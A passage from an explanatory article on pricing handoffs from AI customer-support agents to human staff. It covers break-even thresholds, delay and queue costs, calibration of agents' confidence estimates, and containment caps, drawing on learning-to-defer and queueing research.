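| A worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Handoff for a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Handoff for frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

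The duration figures are changes in the logarithm of time, which are close to ordinary percentages only when they are small. In ordinary percentages, the chats that the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter, and the frustrated ones were about 50% longer.

Repeat contacts are a better guide than ratings to whether the handoff worked. Customers rated the chats the agent handled alone almost as badly as the frustrated handoffs, but they came back no more often than customers served by a person. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication, not to unsolved problems. An operator that converted every lost rating point into lost customers would therefore penalize the agent for its style as well as its failures.

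On that measure, technical handoffs recovered fully but handoffs of frustrated customers did not, partly because of what staff did after taking over. A language model that graded the transcripts rated staff as proactive in 57.5% of technical handoffs but only 44.4% of those with frustrated customers. Staff also asked frustrated customers fewer useful questions and offered them weaker solutions, though they showed both groups about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that staff try less hard once a chat seems beyond saving. If so, an operator could recover some of the loss by sending angry customers to staff trained to help them.

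The experiment can't show how much of the 6 points comes from delay. The researchers matched chats on how they began, so a chat that ended in frustration may have been matched with one that went smoothly, and the workers who stepped in early may have picked chats they could save. But earlier handoffs were followed by fewer repeat contacts whether a program or a person triggered them, so delay is the most plausible common cause.

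### The price of a late handoff

At $15 per contact, a 6-point increase in repeat contacts costs $0.90 per frustrated handoff. The statistical uncertainty in that increase, roughly 2 to 10 points, gives a range of $0.30 to $1.50. Lost customers could cost far more. If frustration made one more customer in a hundred leave, that would add $10 and bring the cost of the delay to $10.90, almost as much as the handoff. No study has measured that percentage for AI agents.

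The cost of delay affects whether it is worth letting the agent try first. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving a contact and can hand over if it fails. Without a cost of delay, trying costs 50% of $12, or $6, compared with $12 for an immediate handoff. If every failed attempt frustrates the customer, trying costs 50% of $22.90, or $11.45, and saves only $0.55. But on Taobao, frustration accounted for only 13% of the chats that staff took over. At that rate, delay adds about $1.40 to the average handoff. The agent should hand over sooner when the customer is already impatient.

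Charging $22.90 instead of $12 for a late handoff in the reward would make the agent keep contacts it should hand off. Once the customer is frustrated, the extra $10.90 is lost whatever the agent does next. If the agent still has a 50% chance of success, keeping the contact costs $20 on average, which is more than a $12 handoff but less than a $22.90 one.

The operator should instead deduct the $10.90 when the customer becomes frustrated, however the contact ends. The deduction is then the same whether the agent keeps the contact or hands it over, so the agent still hands over when it should, and it has a reason to act before the customer loses patience. The $40 would have to be slightly lower, because the $20 it includes for lost customers already covers some who left out of frustration.

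## The break-even rule that turns costs into a penalty

With a $12 handoff and a $40 failure, the agent should hand over any contact that it has less than a 70% chance of solving. If p is the probability that the agent solves the contact, keeping it costs (1 − p) × $40 on average. Handing it over costs $12 whatever p is. The costs are equal at p = 0.70, because 30% of $40 is $12. In general, the agent should hand over when

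(1 − p) × c_w > c_h, which is the same as p < 1 − c_h ÷ c_w.

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. This version assumes that staff solve everything they receive.

The failure cost, c_w, is less certain than the handoff cost and moves the threshold more. The previous section's range for lost customers puts c_w between $30 and $60, which moves the threshold from 0.60 to 0.80. The wage range in the staff-cost section puts a handoff between $10.30 and $13.60, which moves the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.66.

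Small errors in the threshold add little cost, because they affect only contacts for which keeping and escalating cost nearly the same. Keeping a contact with a 65% chance of success costs $14 on average, compared with $12 for escalating it. If contacts were spread evenly over all probabilities, a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.70 would add 20 cents to an average cost of $10.20 per contact. Doubling the error, to a threshold of 0.50, would quadruple the added cost to 80 cents.

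The rule dates from 1957, when Chow, in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine that could reject a badly printed character instead of guessing. Researchers call this choice the reject option. Chow gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarize the usual version, in which an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the machine answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. With the bank's numbers, c is 0.30.

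A support agent only needs to estimate whether a contact's probability is above or below 0.70, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a similar example with c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

### From dollars to reward units

If the staff cost and the failure cost both double, the threshold stays at 0.70. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states more generally that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves the best decisions unchanged. An operator can therefore convert dollars into whatever units its training program uses.

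| Outcome | Dollars | Failure set to −1 | Success set to 1, failure to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves the contact | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent keeps it and fails | −40 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent hands it over | −12 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The middle column of rewards shows the dollar amounts divided by 40, and the last column adds 1 to those values. On that last scale, the handoff reward equals the break-even threshold, so an existing reward is easy to check. A handoff reward of 0.5 means a handoff costs half as much as a failure, or $20 in the example. Zhao and colleagues gave handoffs a reward of 0 on tasks requiring a database change, which implies a threshold of 0.

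Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used German loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. But the bank has the same money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal.

A support operator can make a similar mistake by crediting each solved contact with the $12 it saved and also charging $12 for each handoff. With rewards of +$12 for a solved contact, −$40 for a failure and −$12 for a handoff, the threshold drops from 0.70 to 0.54. If the operator wants to show savings, it should measure each outcome relative to a handoff. The rewards are then +$12, −$28 and $0, and the threshold returns to 0.70.

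### When staff can't solve everything

Staff solved 27 of the 30 contacts they received in the earlier count of 100. Let h be the share that staff solve, here 0.9. If a failure costs $40 whoever is responsible, a handoff costs c_h + (1 − h) × c_w, or $12 + $4 = $16. The agent should hand over when

p < h − c_h ÷ c_w = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for an AI model that can pass its work to a stronger but imperfect one. The formula also changes the earlier estimate that ten extra points of containment cost the operator $160, which included no charge for contacts that staff failed to solve. Charging $40 for those as well reduces the cost to $120.

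Research on learning to defer covers this case, in which the person who takes over can also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag show that if consulting the expert is free, the model should defer whenever its confidence is no higher than the expert's accuracy. In the example, that rule would set the threshold at 0.90, but the $12 staff cost lowers it to 0.60.

The share h can vary widely between types of request. If staff solve only half of the disputes that depend on a reply from the shop, the threshold for those is 0.20. If they solve fewer than 30% of some type of request, a handoff is never worth $12, even when the agent has no chance of solving it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the medical example of a model that is poor at detecting an unusual form of melanoma but should still make the diagnosis if the doctor is even worse at it.

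An operator should measure h on contacts that the agent is unsure about. An average over all contacts will probably be too high for these, because what is hard for the agent is often hard for staff too. Shaikh tested a small coding model with a larger one as backup, and the larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those the small one had failed.

The operator must also avoid charging for staff failures twice. It can either include them in the penalty or deduct $40 from the outcome reward whenever staff fail.

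| How the reward treats staff failures | If staff solve it | If staff fail | Average cost of a handoff | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the penalty | $16 | $16 | $16 | 0.60 |
| Charged in the outcome reward | $12 | $52 | $16 | 0.60 |
| Counted in both | $16 | $56 | $20 | 0.50 |

Madras and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward already includes the expert's errors, the penalty has to shrink by the expert's expected loss, which is $4 here. Including actual staff failures in the reward lets the agent learn which requests staff handle well, but it requires a record of what happened after each handoff. If a simulated customer disappears at the handoff, there is no such record, so the penalty should be $16.

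### One more question

So far the agent has had two choices, but it can also ask the customer a question and then decide. In the missing refund example, we assume for simplicity that staff solve every problem. The agent has a 60% chance of solving the problem now, which is below 0.70, so under the simple rule it would hand the customer over.

The agent could first ask which card the refund was due on. In half of such chats, the reply is useful and the chance of success rises to 95%. In the other half, the customer doesn't know and the chance of success falls to 25%. The delay from asking costs $1.

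| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 40% × $40 = $16 |
| Hand over now | $12 |
| Ask, then act on a useful reply or hand over without one | $1 + (50% × $2) + (50% × $12) = $8 |

Asking is the cheapest choice, even though it doesn't raise the average chance of success, which is still 60% (the mean of 95% and 25%). It saves money because the agent can act differently after each reply. If the replies could only move the chance to 65% or 55%, the agent would hand over in both cases and the question would waste $1.

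Asking remains the best choice as long as the delay costs less than $5, but it can cost more when the customer is impatient. The previous section's illustrative cost of frustrating a customer was $10.90, so if the question has an even chance of frustrating the customer, its expected cost is about $5.45 and the agent should hand over immediately.

The decision to ask this question depends on the agent's starting chance of solving the contact. On the numbers above, the question gets a useful reply about 79% of the time when the agent can solve the contact and about 6% of the time when it can't. At those rates, the agent should hand over at once if its starting chance is below about 24%, ask if it is between 24% and 88%, and act without asking if it is higher. Once the agent has no more useful questions, the 0.70 threshold applies again.

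Decision theorists call the saving from a question its value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to the 1950s and 1960s. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to decide when an AI agent should question its user, weighing the expected benefit against the user's effort. This method matched or beat their best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in four settings, including flight booking and online shopping. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that better-chosen questions raised the average success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. Neither result includes the cost of a customer who gives up.

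When a conversation has many turns, the agent faces an optimal stopping problem. At each turn, it compares the cost of handing over now with the expected cost of continuing, assuming it makes the best choice at each later turn. An operator can calculate the expected cost of continuing by starting from the last turn, where only the break-even rule applies, and working backwards.

Shaikh's simulation shows how much the later choices can matter. A model worked through 40 steps, each of which gave it some evidence about whether it would succeed. A rule that considered only two options, handing over now or finishing the task, handed over 62% of tasks at the first step. The optimal rule handed over 40% of tasks in total, got more answers right (96.0% against 93.4%), and used less computing.

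The optimal threshold in that simulation stayed below 0.10 for almost the whole task and jumped to 0.75 at the final step. A support agent shouldn't wait that long to escalate, because the simulation's cost for each extra step was only 0.2% of the cost of an error. That would be 8 cents in the bank's case, which undervalues a customer's patience.

Some systems avoid the backward calculation by keeping one threshold throughout. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), a method for moving a task from a cheap model to a stronger one, switches at the first checkpoint where a failure score reaches a limit. Its developers choose the limit on development data to get the most successes within a budget, and fix it before the final test. The score can only rise, so a useful reply about the card could not cancel an earlier sign of trouble. Customer-service researchers studied when to hand off chats before modern language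 models. *Time to Transfer* (2020) aimed to predict when a person should take over, based on the chat so far, including the customer's mood.

### Whether language models follow the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the break-even threshold, 1 − c_h ÷ c_w, is the only one that minimizes expected cost when the agent's probability estimates are accurate. They also prove that if the estimates are all too high or all too low by the same amount, the expected cost rises as that amount grows.

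The eight language models tested were given a stated accuracy with each case, and their escalation thresholds differed. When the instructions gave no costs, the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its predictions even if they were certain to be right.

Larger models were not consistently more cautious. The larger of two Qwen models had a threshold of 81% and the smaller one 56%, while in the GPT-5 family the smaller model was more cautious.

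The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

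Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before choosing. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong, although the model was given the accuracy and only had to compare it with 75%. An operator that writes "a handoff costs $12 and a failure costs $40" into the agent's instructions therefore can't assume the agent will apply the rule.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy, calculate the expected cost and compare the two options. With the original wording, the fine-tuned model chose correctly in 100% of test cases, including movie recommendations, which it had not seen in training.

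When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used accuracy figures it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability because many test cases used extreme costs. If an error costs 50 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, and any guess near 80% leads to the right choice. At a ratio of four, the score without the accuracy statement was only 48% to 68%. The bank's ratio is 3.3, so its agent would also depend on a good estimate.

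These were single yes-or-no predictions, not support conversations. No customer was waiting, and the models could not ask a question or check an account. The eight models are also older than today's best, so their individual thresholds are less useful than the finding that an operator has to measure its own model.

### The right penalty with the wrong estimate

An agent that overestimates its chance of success by 15 points will treat a contact with a 55% chance as if it had a 70% chance. It will therefore keep too many contacts even if the penalty is right. In a made-up set of 100 contacts, 40 have a 95% chance of success, 20 have 80%, 20 have 60% and 20 have 30%. Staff again solve everything they receive.

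| The agent's estimates | Handoffs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | $720 |
| 15 points too high | 20 | $800 |
| 15 points too low | 60 | $800 |

The overconfident agent keeps the contacts with a 60% chance, at $16 each instead of $12. The underconfident agent hands over the contacts with an 80% chance, at $12 each instead of $8. Shaikh proves that when the threshold is correct, such losses can't exceed the failure cost multiplied by the average size of the error in the estimates. That limit is $6 per contact here, far above the actual loss of 80 cents, because most errors don't change the decision.

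Overconfidence is the more common problem in studies of AI agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks and estimate the chance that each had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
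| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models reported lower confidence when asked partway through a task, but this was little help in deciding when to stop, because confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. A support agent that escalated whenever its confidence fell would hand over many contacts it would have solved.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguished models' errors in estimating their chance of success from errors in acting on those estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Declining paid nothing, so a model should have accepted only if its chance of success was above 50%. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts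 they should have declined.

An average can hide these errors. In experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's escalation behavior implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%. But the implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments. A support agent with the same pattern could have a normal-looking handoff rate while handing over the wrong contacts.

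### Whether to correct the estimate or the penalty

The operator could offset a 15-point overestimate by cutting the penalty from $12 to $6. The agent would then hand over whenever its estimate was below 85%, which means a true chance below 70%. This works for the average contact but not for the blocked card in the previous section, where a failure costs $90 and the correct threshold is 87%. Adding 15 points to that threshold gives a cutoff above 100%, so no penalty can correct for the overestimate.

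The operator can avoid this problem by correcting the agent's estimates against past outcomes. If the agent solved only 70% of the contacts it rated at 85%, the operator replaces 85% with 70% and leaves the penalty at $12. The operator can't tell whether the agent would have solved a contact it handed over, so the operator also needs to let the agent keep a small random sample of the contacts it would normally hand over.

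Kaddour and colleagues tried a standard correction of this kind, Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to past estimates and outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success rates from 42 points to 1. But rescaling the estimates doesn't change their order, so it could not make them better at separating successful attempts from failed ones. A successful attempt had received a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

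That limit can be expensive. The average chance of success in the 100 contacts above is 72%. An agent that gave every contact this estimate would be right on average, but it would keep all 100 and cost the operator $1,120. The overconfident agent costs only $800 because it can recognize the worst contacts.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had an agent state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks and rewarded it when that confidence matched the final outcome. The average calibration gap fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from learning that most attempts fail, but the agent also became better at distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56%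 and 66%, depending on the version of the reward.

The agent mainly got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly get better at recognizing which of several attempts at the same task was going wrong, although a test in a second text game found some early improvement. For a support agent, this kind of training looks more promising for deciding on handoffs at the first message than for noticing that a conversation has started to fail.

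If the estimates rank contacts correctly but remain too high or too low, Elkan recommends finding a new cutoff by experiment. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. The bank could set one for card deliveries and another for blocked cards. It would have to check them again whenever its costs changed, since *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that the best solution for an imperfect model depends on the cost ratio.

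These corrections suit an operator that compares an explicit estimate with a cutoff. An agent trained on the three-outcome reward may never state a probability, and the case for leaving its penalty alone is stronger. It loses $40 each time it keeps a contact and fails, so training itself discourages overconfidence. If the operator had cut the penalty to $6 to compensate for overconfidence, a well-trained agent would hand over contacts it had up to an 85% chance of resolving. But training can't correct errors on contacts it doesn't include, so an agent that practices on simulated customers who always know which card they used may still be overconfident with real ones.

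## How the price of a handoff changes with the queue

The $12 staff cost is based on staffing that rises and falls with the number of handoffs. Within a shift the roster is fixed, so one more handoff adds nothing to wages but makes the customers who arrive after it wait longer. A fixed $12 penalty can therefore be too high when staff are idle and far too low during a rush.

### How much delay one handoff causes

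This example assumes a desk with one member of staff who can serve 10 contacts an hour. Each contact takes six minutes, rather than the bank's usual 18, to keep the numbers round. With 18-minute contacts and an equally busy desk, every delay below would be three times as long.

Let μ be the number of contacts the desk can serve in an hour and λ the number the agent hands over. If arrivals and service times vary at random, the standard queueing formula puts the average customer's time at the desk, including service, at 1/(μ − λ) hours. One extra contact adds μ/(μ − λ)² hours to all customers' time together. Subtracting the extra customer's own time leaves the delay for everyone else:

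μ ÷ (μ − λ)² − 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

At 6 handoffs an hour, the delay that each handoff causes is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375 hours, or about 22 minutes. At 9 an hour, it is 10 − 1 = 9 hours. A 50% increase in handoffs therefore makes the delay from each one 24 times as long.

To put this in dollars, the bank needs to put a price on waiting. Suppose an hour's wait makes 2% of customers leave, and each customer is worth $1,000. An hour's wait costs the bank an average of $20 per customer.

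| Handoffs an hour | Delay for others | Congestion cost of one more handoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.375 hours | $7.50 |
| 8 | 2 hours | $40 |
| 9 | 9 hours | $180 |

At 8 an hour, a handoff costs the other customers as much as a failed contact costs the bank. Above that rate, the agent should keep even a contact it cannot solve, at least until the queue shortens. For simplicity, the example leaves out the handed-over customer's own wait, which would add $3 at 6 an hour and $18 at 9.

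The $180 is extreme for two reasons. First, it is a long-run average. A desk that starts the day empty takes many hours to build up such a queue, so a short rush does less harm. Second, it is for a one-person desk. By the same kind of calculation, an extra handoff to a team of ten would cause about 52 minutes of delay at 90% occupancy, instead of nine hours. At 60% occupancy it would cause only about one minute, so a large team can ignore the queue for much of the day.

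### Pricing the queue as it stands

If the agent knows how many customers are at the desk, it can use a more accurate handoff price than an hourly average. With 6 handoffs an hour, an extra handoff to an empty desk delays later customers by a total of 0.15 hours, which costs $3. Each customer already at the desk adds another $3, because a longer queue takes longer to clear and more people arrive while it does.

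| Customers at the desk | Price of a handoff | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | 0.93 |
| 3 | $12 | 0.70 |
| 9 | $30 | 0.25 |
| 13 | $42 | None (the agent keeps every contact) |

These thresholds come from the break-even rule with a $40 failure cost and staff who solve everything. They also assume the agent keeps handing over 6 contacts an hour. If it hands over fewer when the queue is long, the queue clears sooner and the price rises more slowly. But if the bank expected 9 handoffs an hour for the rest of the day, each customer at the desk would add $18 to the price of a handoff instead of $3.

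In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule of this form is optimal for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. Their rule replaces c_h in the break-even rule with the expert's fee plus the expected future cost of making the queue one question longer. In their examples, the threshold falls as the queue grows. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) use a simpler price for social media posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, much like the $3 per customer, and send a post to a reviewer only if the loss avoided is larger than this price.

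For salaried staff on a fixed roster, the queue price replaces the $12. If an outsourcer charges a fee for every handoff, the operator should add the queue price to the fee.

### When some contacts take longer than others

The price of a handoff also has to reflect how much staff time each type of request needs. In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) model this in two stages. Each contact first reaches a chatbot, and the operator chooses how much to spend on the attempt, from nothing up to a fixed maximum. If the chatbot fails, the contact joins a queue for its type. One staff member serves all the queues, one contact at a time.

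The researchers first look for the lowest constant level of chatbot spending that lets staff keep up with every type of contact. For each type, unresolved contacts must not arrive faster than staff can serve them. Each of these constraints has a multiplier, which is the extra spending that one more unresolved contact of that type would require.

In a made-up case, one contact arrives every 10 minutes. Half are disputes, which take staff 20 minutes, and half are delivery queries, which take 10. The average contact therefore brings 15 minutes of work, and the chatbot has to remove 5 of them. A full chatbot attempt costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time, so it saves an average of 16 minutes on a dispute but only 8 on a query. The operator should use the chatbot on disputes, where each minute of staff time saved costs $1 ÷ 16, or 6.25 cents. At that rate, one more unresolved dispute costs $1.25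 and one more unresolved query costs about 63 cents.

These multipliers depend on success rates and service times that an operator may not know at first. The paper's control policy learns them along the way. It turns the chatbot on for a contact when

r × p × Q ≥ V,

where Q is the number of contacts of that type in the queue, p is an optimistic estimate of the chatbot's success rate, r is the penalty for leaving such a contact unfinished, and V sets how much weight chatbot spending gets. Staff serve the queue where the penalty, the queue length and the estimated speed of service have the largest product. The optimism makes the policy try the chatbot on types it knows little about.

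Montanari and colleagues measure the policy by its regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy that knows all the rates from the start. For K types and T contacts, regret grows no faster than K√(T log T). If we ignore the logarithm, a hundred times as many contacts would reduce the bound on extra cost per contact about tenfold. The proof assumes that staff and chatbot together can handle contacts faster than they arrive. In simulations with five invented request types, the policy cost less than always using the chatbot, never using it, or using estimates without the optimism.

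The most important assumption is that the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, which makes the best choice always all or nothing. A real support agent probably solves many contacts in its first few messages and gains less from each later message. It would then often be worth making a short attempt and handing over if it fails, which the on/off rule doesn't allow.

The model also leaves out costs that matter to the bank. It assumes the chatbot always detects its own failures, so it has no equivalent of the $40. It penalizes only contacts still unfinished at the end, not the time customers spend waiting. It also keeps the mix of request types the same at every hour, so it can't represent a predictable rush, such as blocked cards on a Saturday. The multipliers are useful for setting one request type's price relative to another's, but the policy is not ready to run a support desk.

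### Gatekeepers and their two queues

Researchers studied the same choice in people long before language models. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) model a gatekeeper, a worker who sees each customer first and either attempts the problem or refers it to a specialist. The harder the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. They derive the best referral rate from the two workers' costs and then ask how to pay a gatekeeper whose ability the firm can't observe. A bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the right decisions, and the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served. Penalizing an AI agent for escalations but not for failures would amount to a bonus based only on the referral rate.

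In their model, pay does not change with congestion during a shift, but an AI agent's penalty can change from minute to minute. Designers of telephone systems explored a similar idea early on. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combined predictions about automated calls with a model of the queue to reach a person. In *Complementary Computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007), the decision to transfer a caller to a receptionist depended on how well the speech system was likely to do and how busy the receptionists were.

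Dada and colleagues add congestion to the gatekeeper model. Their front-line worker chooses between continuing, making a warm transfer and making a cold one, and the best choice depends on how many attempts have failed, whether another customer has just arrived, and whether an expert is free. If continuing is best when a new customer has arrived, it is also best when nobody has, and if it is best when an expert is free, it is also best when all the experts are busy.

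A front-line worker has reason to transfer a customer sooner when more customers are waiting for that worker, and later when more are waiting for the expert. With a waiting room for six, cold transfers only and at most two attempts per customer, a simple rule of transferring the customer after a failed first attempt if at least three others were waiting came close to the best profit. *Gatekeepers at work*, an empirical study of midwives, likewise found that midwives with more patients referred more of them to specialists.

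An AI agent can serve many customers at once, so it has almost no queue of its own. As the queue for staff grows, the agent should keep trying for longer before it hands over. If an operator copied the three-in-the-waiting-room rule from a human call center and applied it to the queue for staff, the agent would hand over most when staff were busiest. The chatbot in Dada and colleagues' model makes every attempt its developers have programmed and then transfers the customer, regardless of congestion, so the model doesn't show how an AI agent's escalation penalty should change with the queue.

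The model helps with staffing. In the paper's one fully worked scenario, a firm without a chatbot makes its highest profit, 1.70 per period, with three front-line workers who transfer every customer after a failed first attempt.

| Design | Front-line workers | After a failed first attempt | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | Transfer | 1.70 |
| Chatbot added, nothing else changed | 3 | Transfer | 2.40 |
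| Chatbot and a new transfer rule | 3 | Continue | 2.70 |
| Best design overall | 2 | Continue | 2.82 |

Dada and colleagues conclude that adding a chatbot need not reduce staffing, because the firm can use the freed time to improve service and attract more customers. The table supports a weaker claim, since the best design cuts one of the three workers, but keeping all three lowers profit by only 4%. In other scenarios, where training a chatbot is cheap and wages are not low, the firm does best with no front-line workers. An operator's agent may therefore not empty the queue for staff, and a lower wage bill is not the only possible gain.

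### A moving penalty or a fixed one

Suppose the bank fixes its penalty at $7.50, the average congestion cost at 6 handoffs an hour. At that rate the desk is empty 40% of the time, and a handoff then would cost $3. The agent still keeps a contact with an 85% chance of success, at an expected cost of $6. When nine customers are at the desk, the agent hands over a contact with a 70% chance of success, which saves the bank $12 but costs the other customers $30. A penalty that changes with the length of the queue avoids both mistakes.

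How much this saves in practice is uncertain. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) simulates content moderation with five reviewers and reports that a moving threshold cut total cost by 55% compared with a fixed one. But under the fixed threshold, the reviewers had an average of only 0.22 tasks waiting or under review, so they were busy about 4% of the time while severe errors reached 41%. A better fixed threshold would surely have used them more.

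Saketos and colleagues provide a better test, using mathematical and medical questions instead of customers. When experts were slow, policies that took the queue into account generally beat those that ignored it by a wide margin. They had no advantage when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, because no queue formed.

The main objection is that it is unfair to treat customers with the same problem differently depending on the queue. A customer whose problem the agent has a 70% chance of solving reaches a person at ten in the morning. At noon, with nine others at the desk, a customer with the same problem stays with the agent and has a 30% chance of getting no solution. Neither customer knows why. Human services also treat people differently when they are busy. The midwives in *Gatekeepers at work*, for example, gave fewer epidurals to mothers with uncomplicated needs at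 busy times.

A fixed penalty also treats the two customers differently, since the one at noon would wait almost an hour for a person. But that customer could choose to wait, and a moving penalty removes that choice unless the operator exempts requests for a person. That exemption makes the objection much weaker. The failure cost also protects customers with the most at stake. With nine customers at the desk, the agent keeps an average contact that has a 60% chance of success, but it hands over a blocked-card contact with the same chance, because keeping it would cost $36 on average and a handoff costs $30.

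A changing penalty also makes the agent harder to train. If half the training contacts carry a $3 penalty and half carry $30, an agent that can't see the queue will act as if every handoff cost $16.50, which is wrong in both cases. The agent has to observe the queue, and its training has to include long queues as well as ordinary ones. An operator whose agent gives reliable probabilities can avoid this problem by having its routing software look up the current threshold.

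A long queue also leaves the operator with less information about accuracy, because it reduces the number of expert reviews and delays their results. In Saketos and colleagues' setting, these reviews are the only way to learn whether an answer was right. A version of their method that relied on its early estimates sometimes stopped sending questions for review too soon, so its mistakes went undetected. To prevent this, they assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence allows, which sends more questions to experts at first.

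A hard limit on handoffs is simpler than a penalty that changes with the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each period, such as a working day. This protects staff from overload, but a daily limit can run out by mid-afternoon, and a customer who reports a blocked card after that can't reach a person.

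### Extra staff at the peak

The bank could also keep the penalty unchanged and put a second person on the desk when it expects 9 handoffs an hour. The table compares this with raising the penalty enough that the agent keeps three of the 9 contacts, each with a 70% chance of success. The figures are long-run averages and assume the extra person costs $30 an hour.

| Response to the peak | Waiting, per hour | Added failures | Added wages | Total |
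|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $162 | $0 | $0 | $162 |
| Higher penalty, six handoffs | $18 | $36 | $0 | $54 |
| Second person, nine handoffs | $5 | $0 | $30 | $35 |

Both responses are far better than doing nothing, and adding a second person is the cheaper of the two. At 6 handoffs an hour, though, a second person would cost $30 in wages and save only about $17 of waiting.

The bank can roster a second person only for a peak it expects, and usually for longer than the peak lasts, but it can raise the penalty within seconds when a card network fails and many customers write in at once. For most operators, it makes sense to staff for the predictable peaks, keep the penalty fixed, and raise it only when the queue grows longer than the roster allowed for.

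If the surcharge applies most days, the desk is probably short of staff. Wang and Rachev prove that no threshold can control both the queue and the errors when cases that must go to a person arrive faster than staff can handle them. If a desk serves 10 contacts an hour, 11 customers an hour who insist on a person will overwhelm it, whatever the penalty.

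## How a containment target becomes an extra charge on every handoff

A containment target of 80% lets the bank's agent hand over at most 20 of every 100 contacts. If costs alone would lead it to hand over 34, it has to keep 14 that staff could have settled more cheaply. The operator can achieve this by charging the agent more than the $12 a handoff costs.

The extra charge depends on how many contacts lie near the 0.70 threshold, so the example now needs a distribution of success probabilities. Suppose the share of contacts with a chance of success below x is x³. The average chance is then 75%, and 34.3% of contacts (0.7³) fall below the threshold. This formula is made up for the example, which again assumes that staff solve every contact they receive.

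### The cheapest way to stay under a cap

With only 20 handoffs for every 100 contacts, the agent should use them on the contacts it is least likely to solve. Moving a handoff from a contact it has a 50% chance of solving to one it has a 65% chance of solving would raise the expected cost by 15% of $40, or $6. The lowest 20% of contacts are those with a chance below 0.585, because 0.585³ is 0.20. Keeping a contact at that cutoff costs $16.61 on average. If each handoff also costs the agent $16.61, made up of the $12 staff cost and an extra charge of $4.61, it will hand over only the contacts below the cutoff.

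Mathematicians call the $4.61 a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda). Adding it to the cost of each handoff keeps the agent within the cap, even though the agent has no information about the cap. It is also the cap's shadow price, meaning the cost saved by allowing one more handoff. The agent would use a 21st handoff on a contact at the cutoff, where the operator would spend $12 to avoid an expected loss of $16.61, saving $4.61.

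In general, the operator wants the lowest average cost per contact while the handoff rate stays at or below a cap H. The standard method adds a charge for exceeding the cap and minimizes

average cost + λ × (handoff rate − H), with λ ≥ 0.

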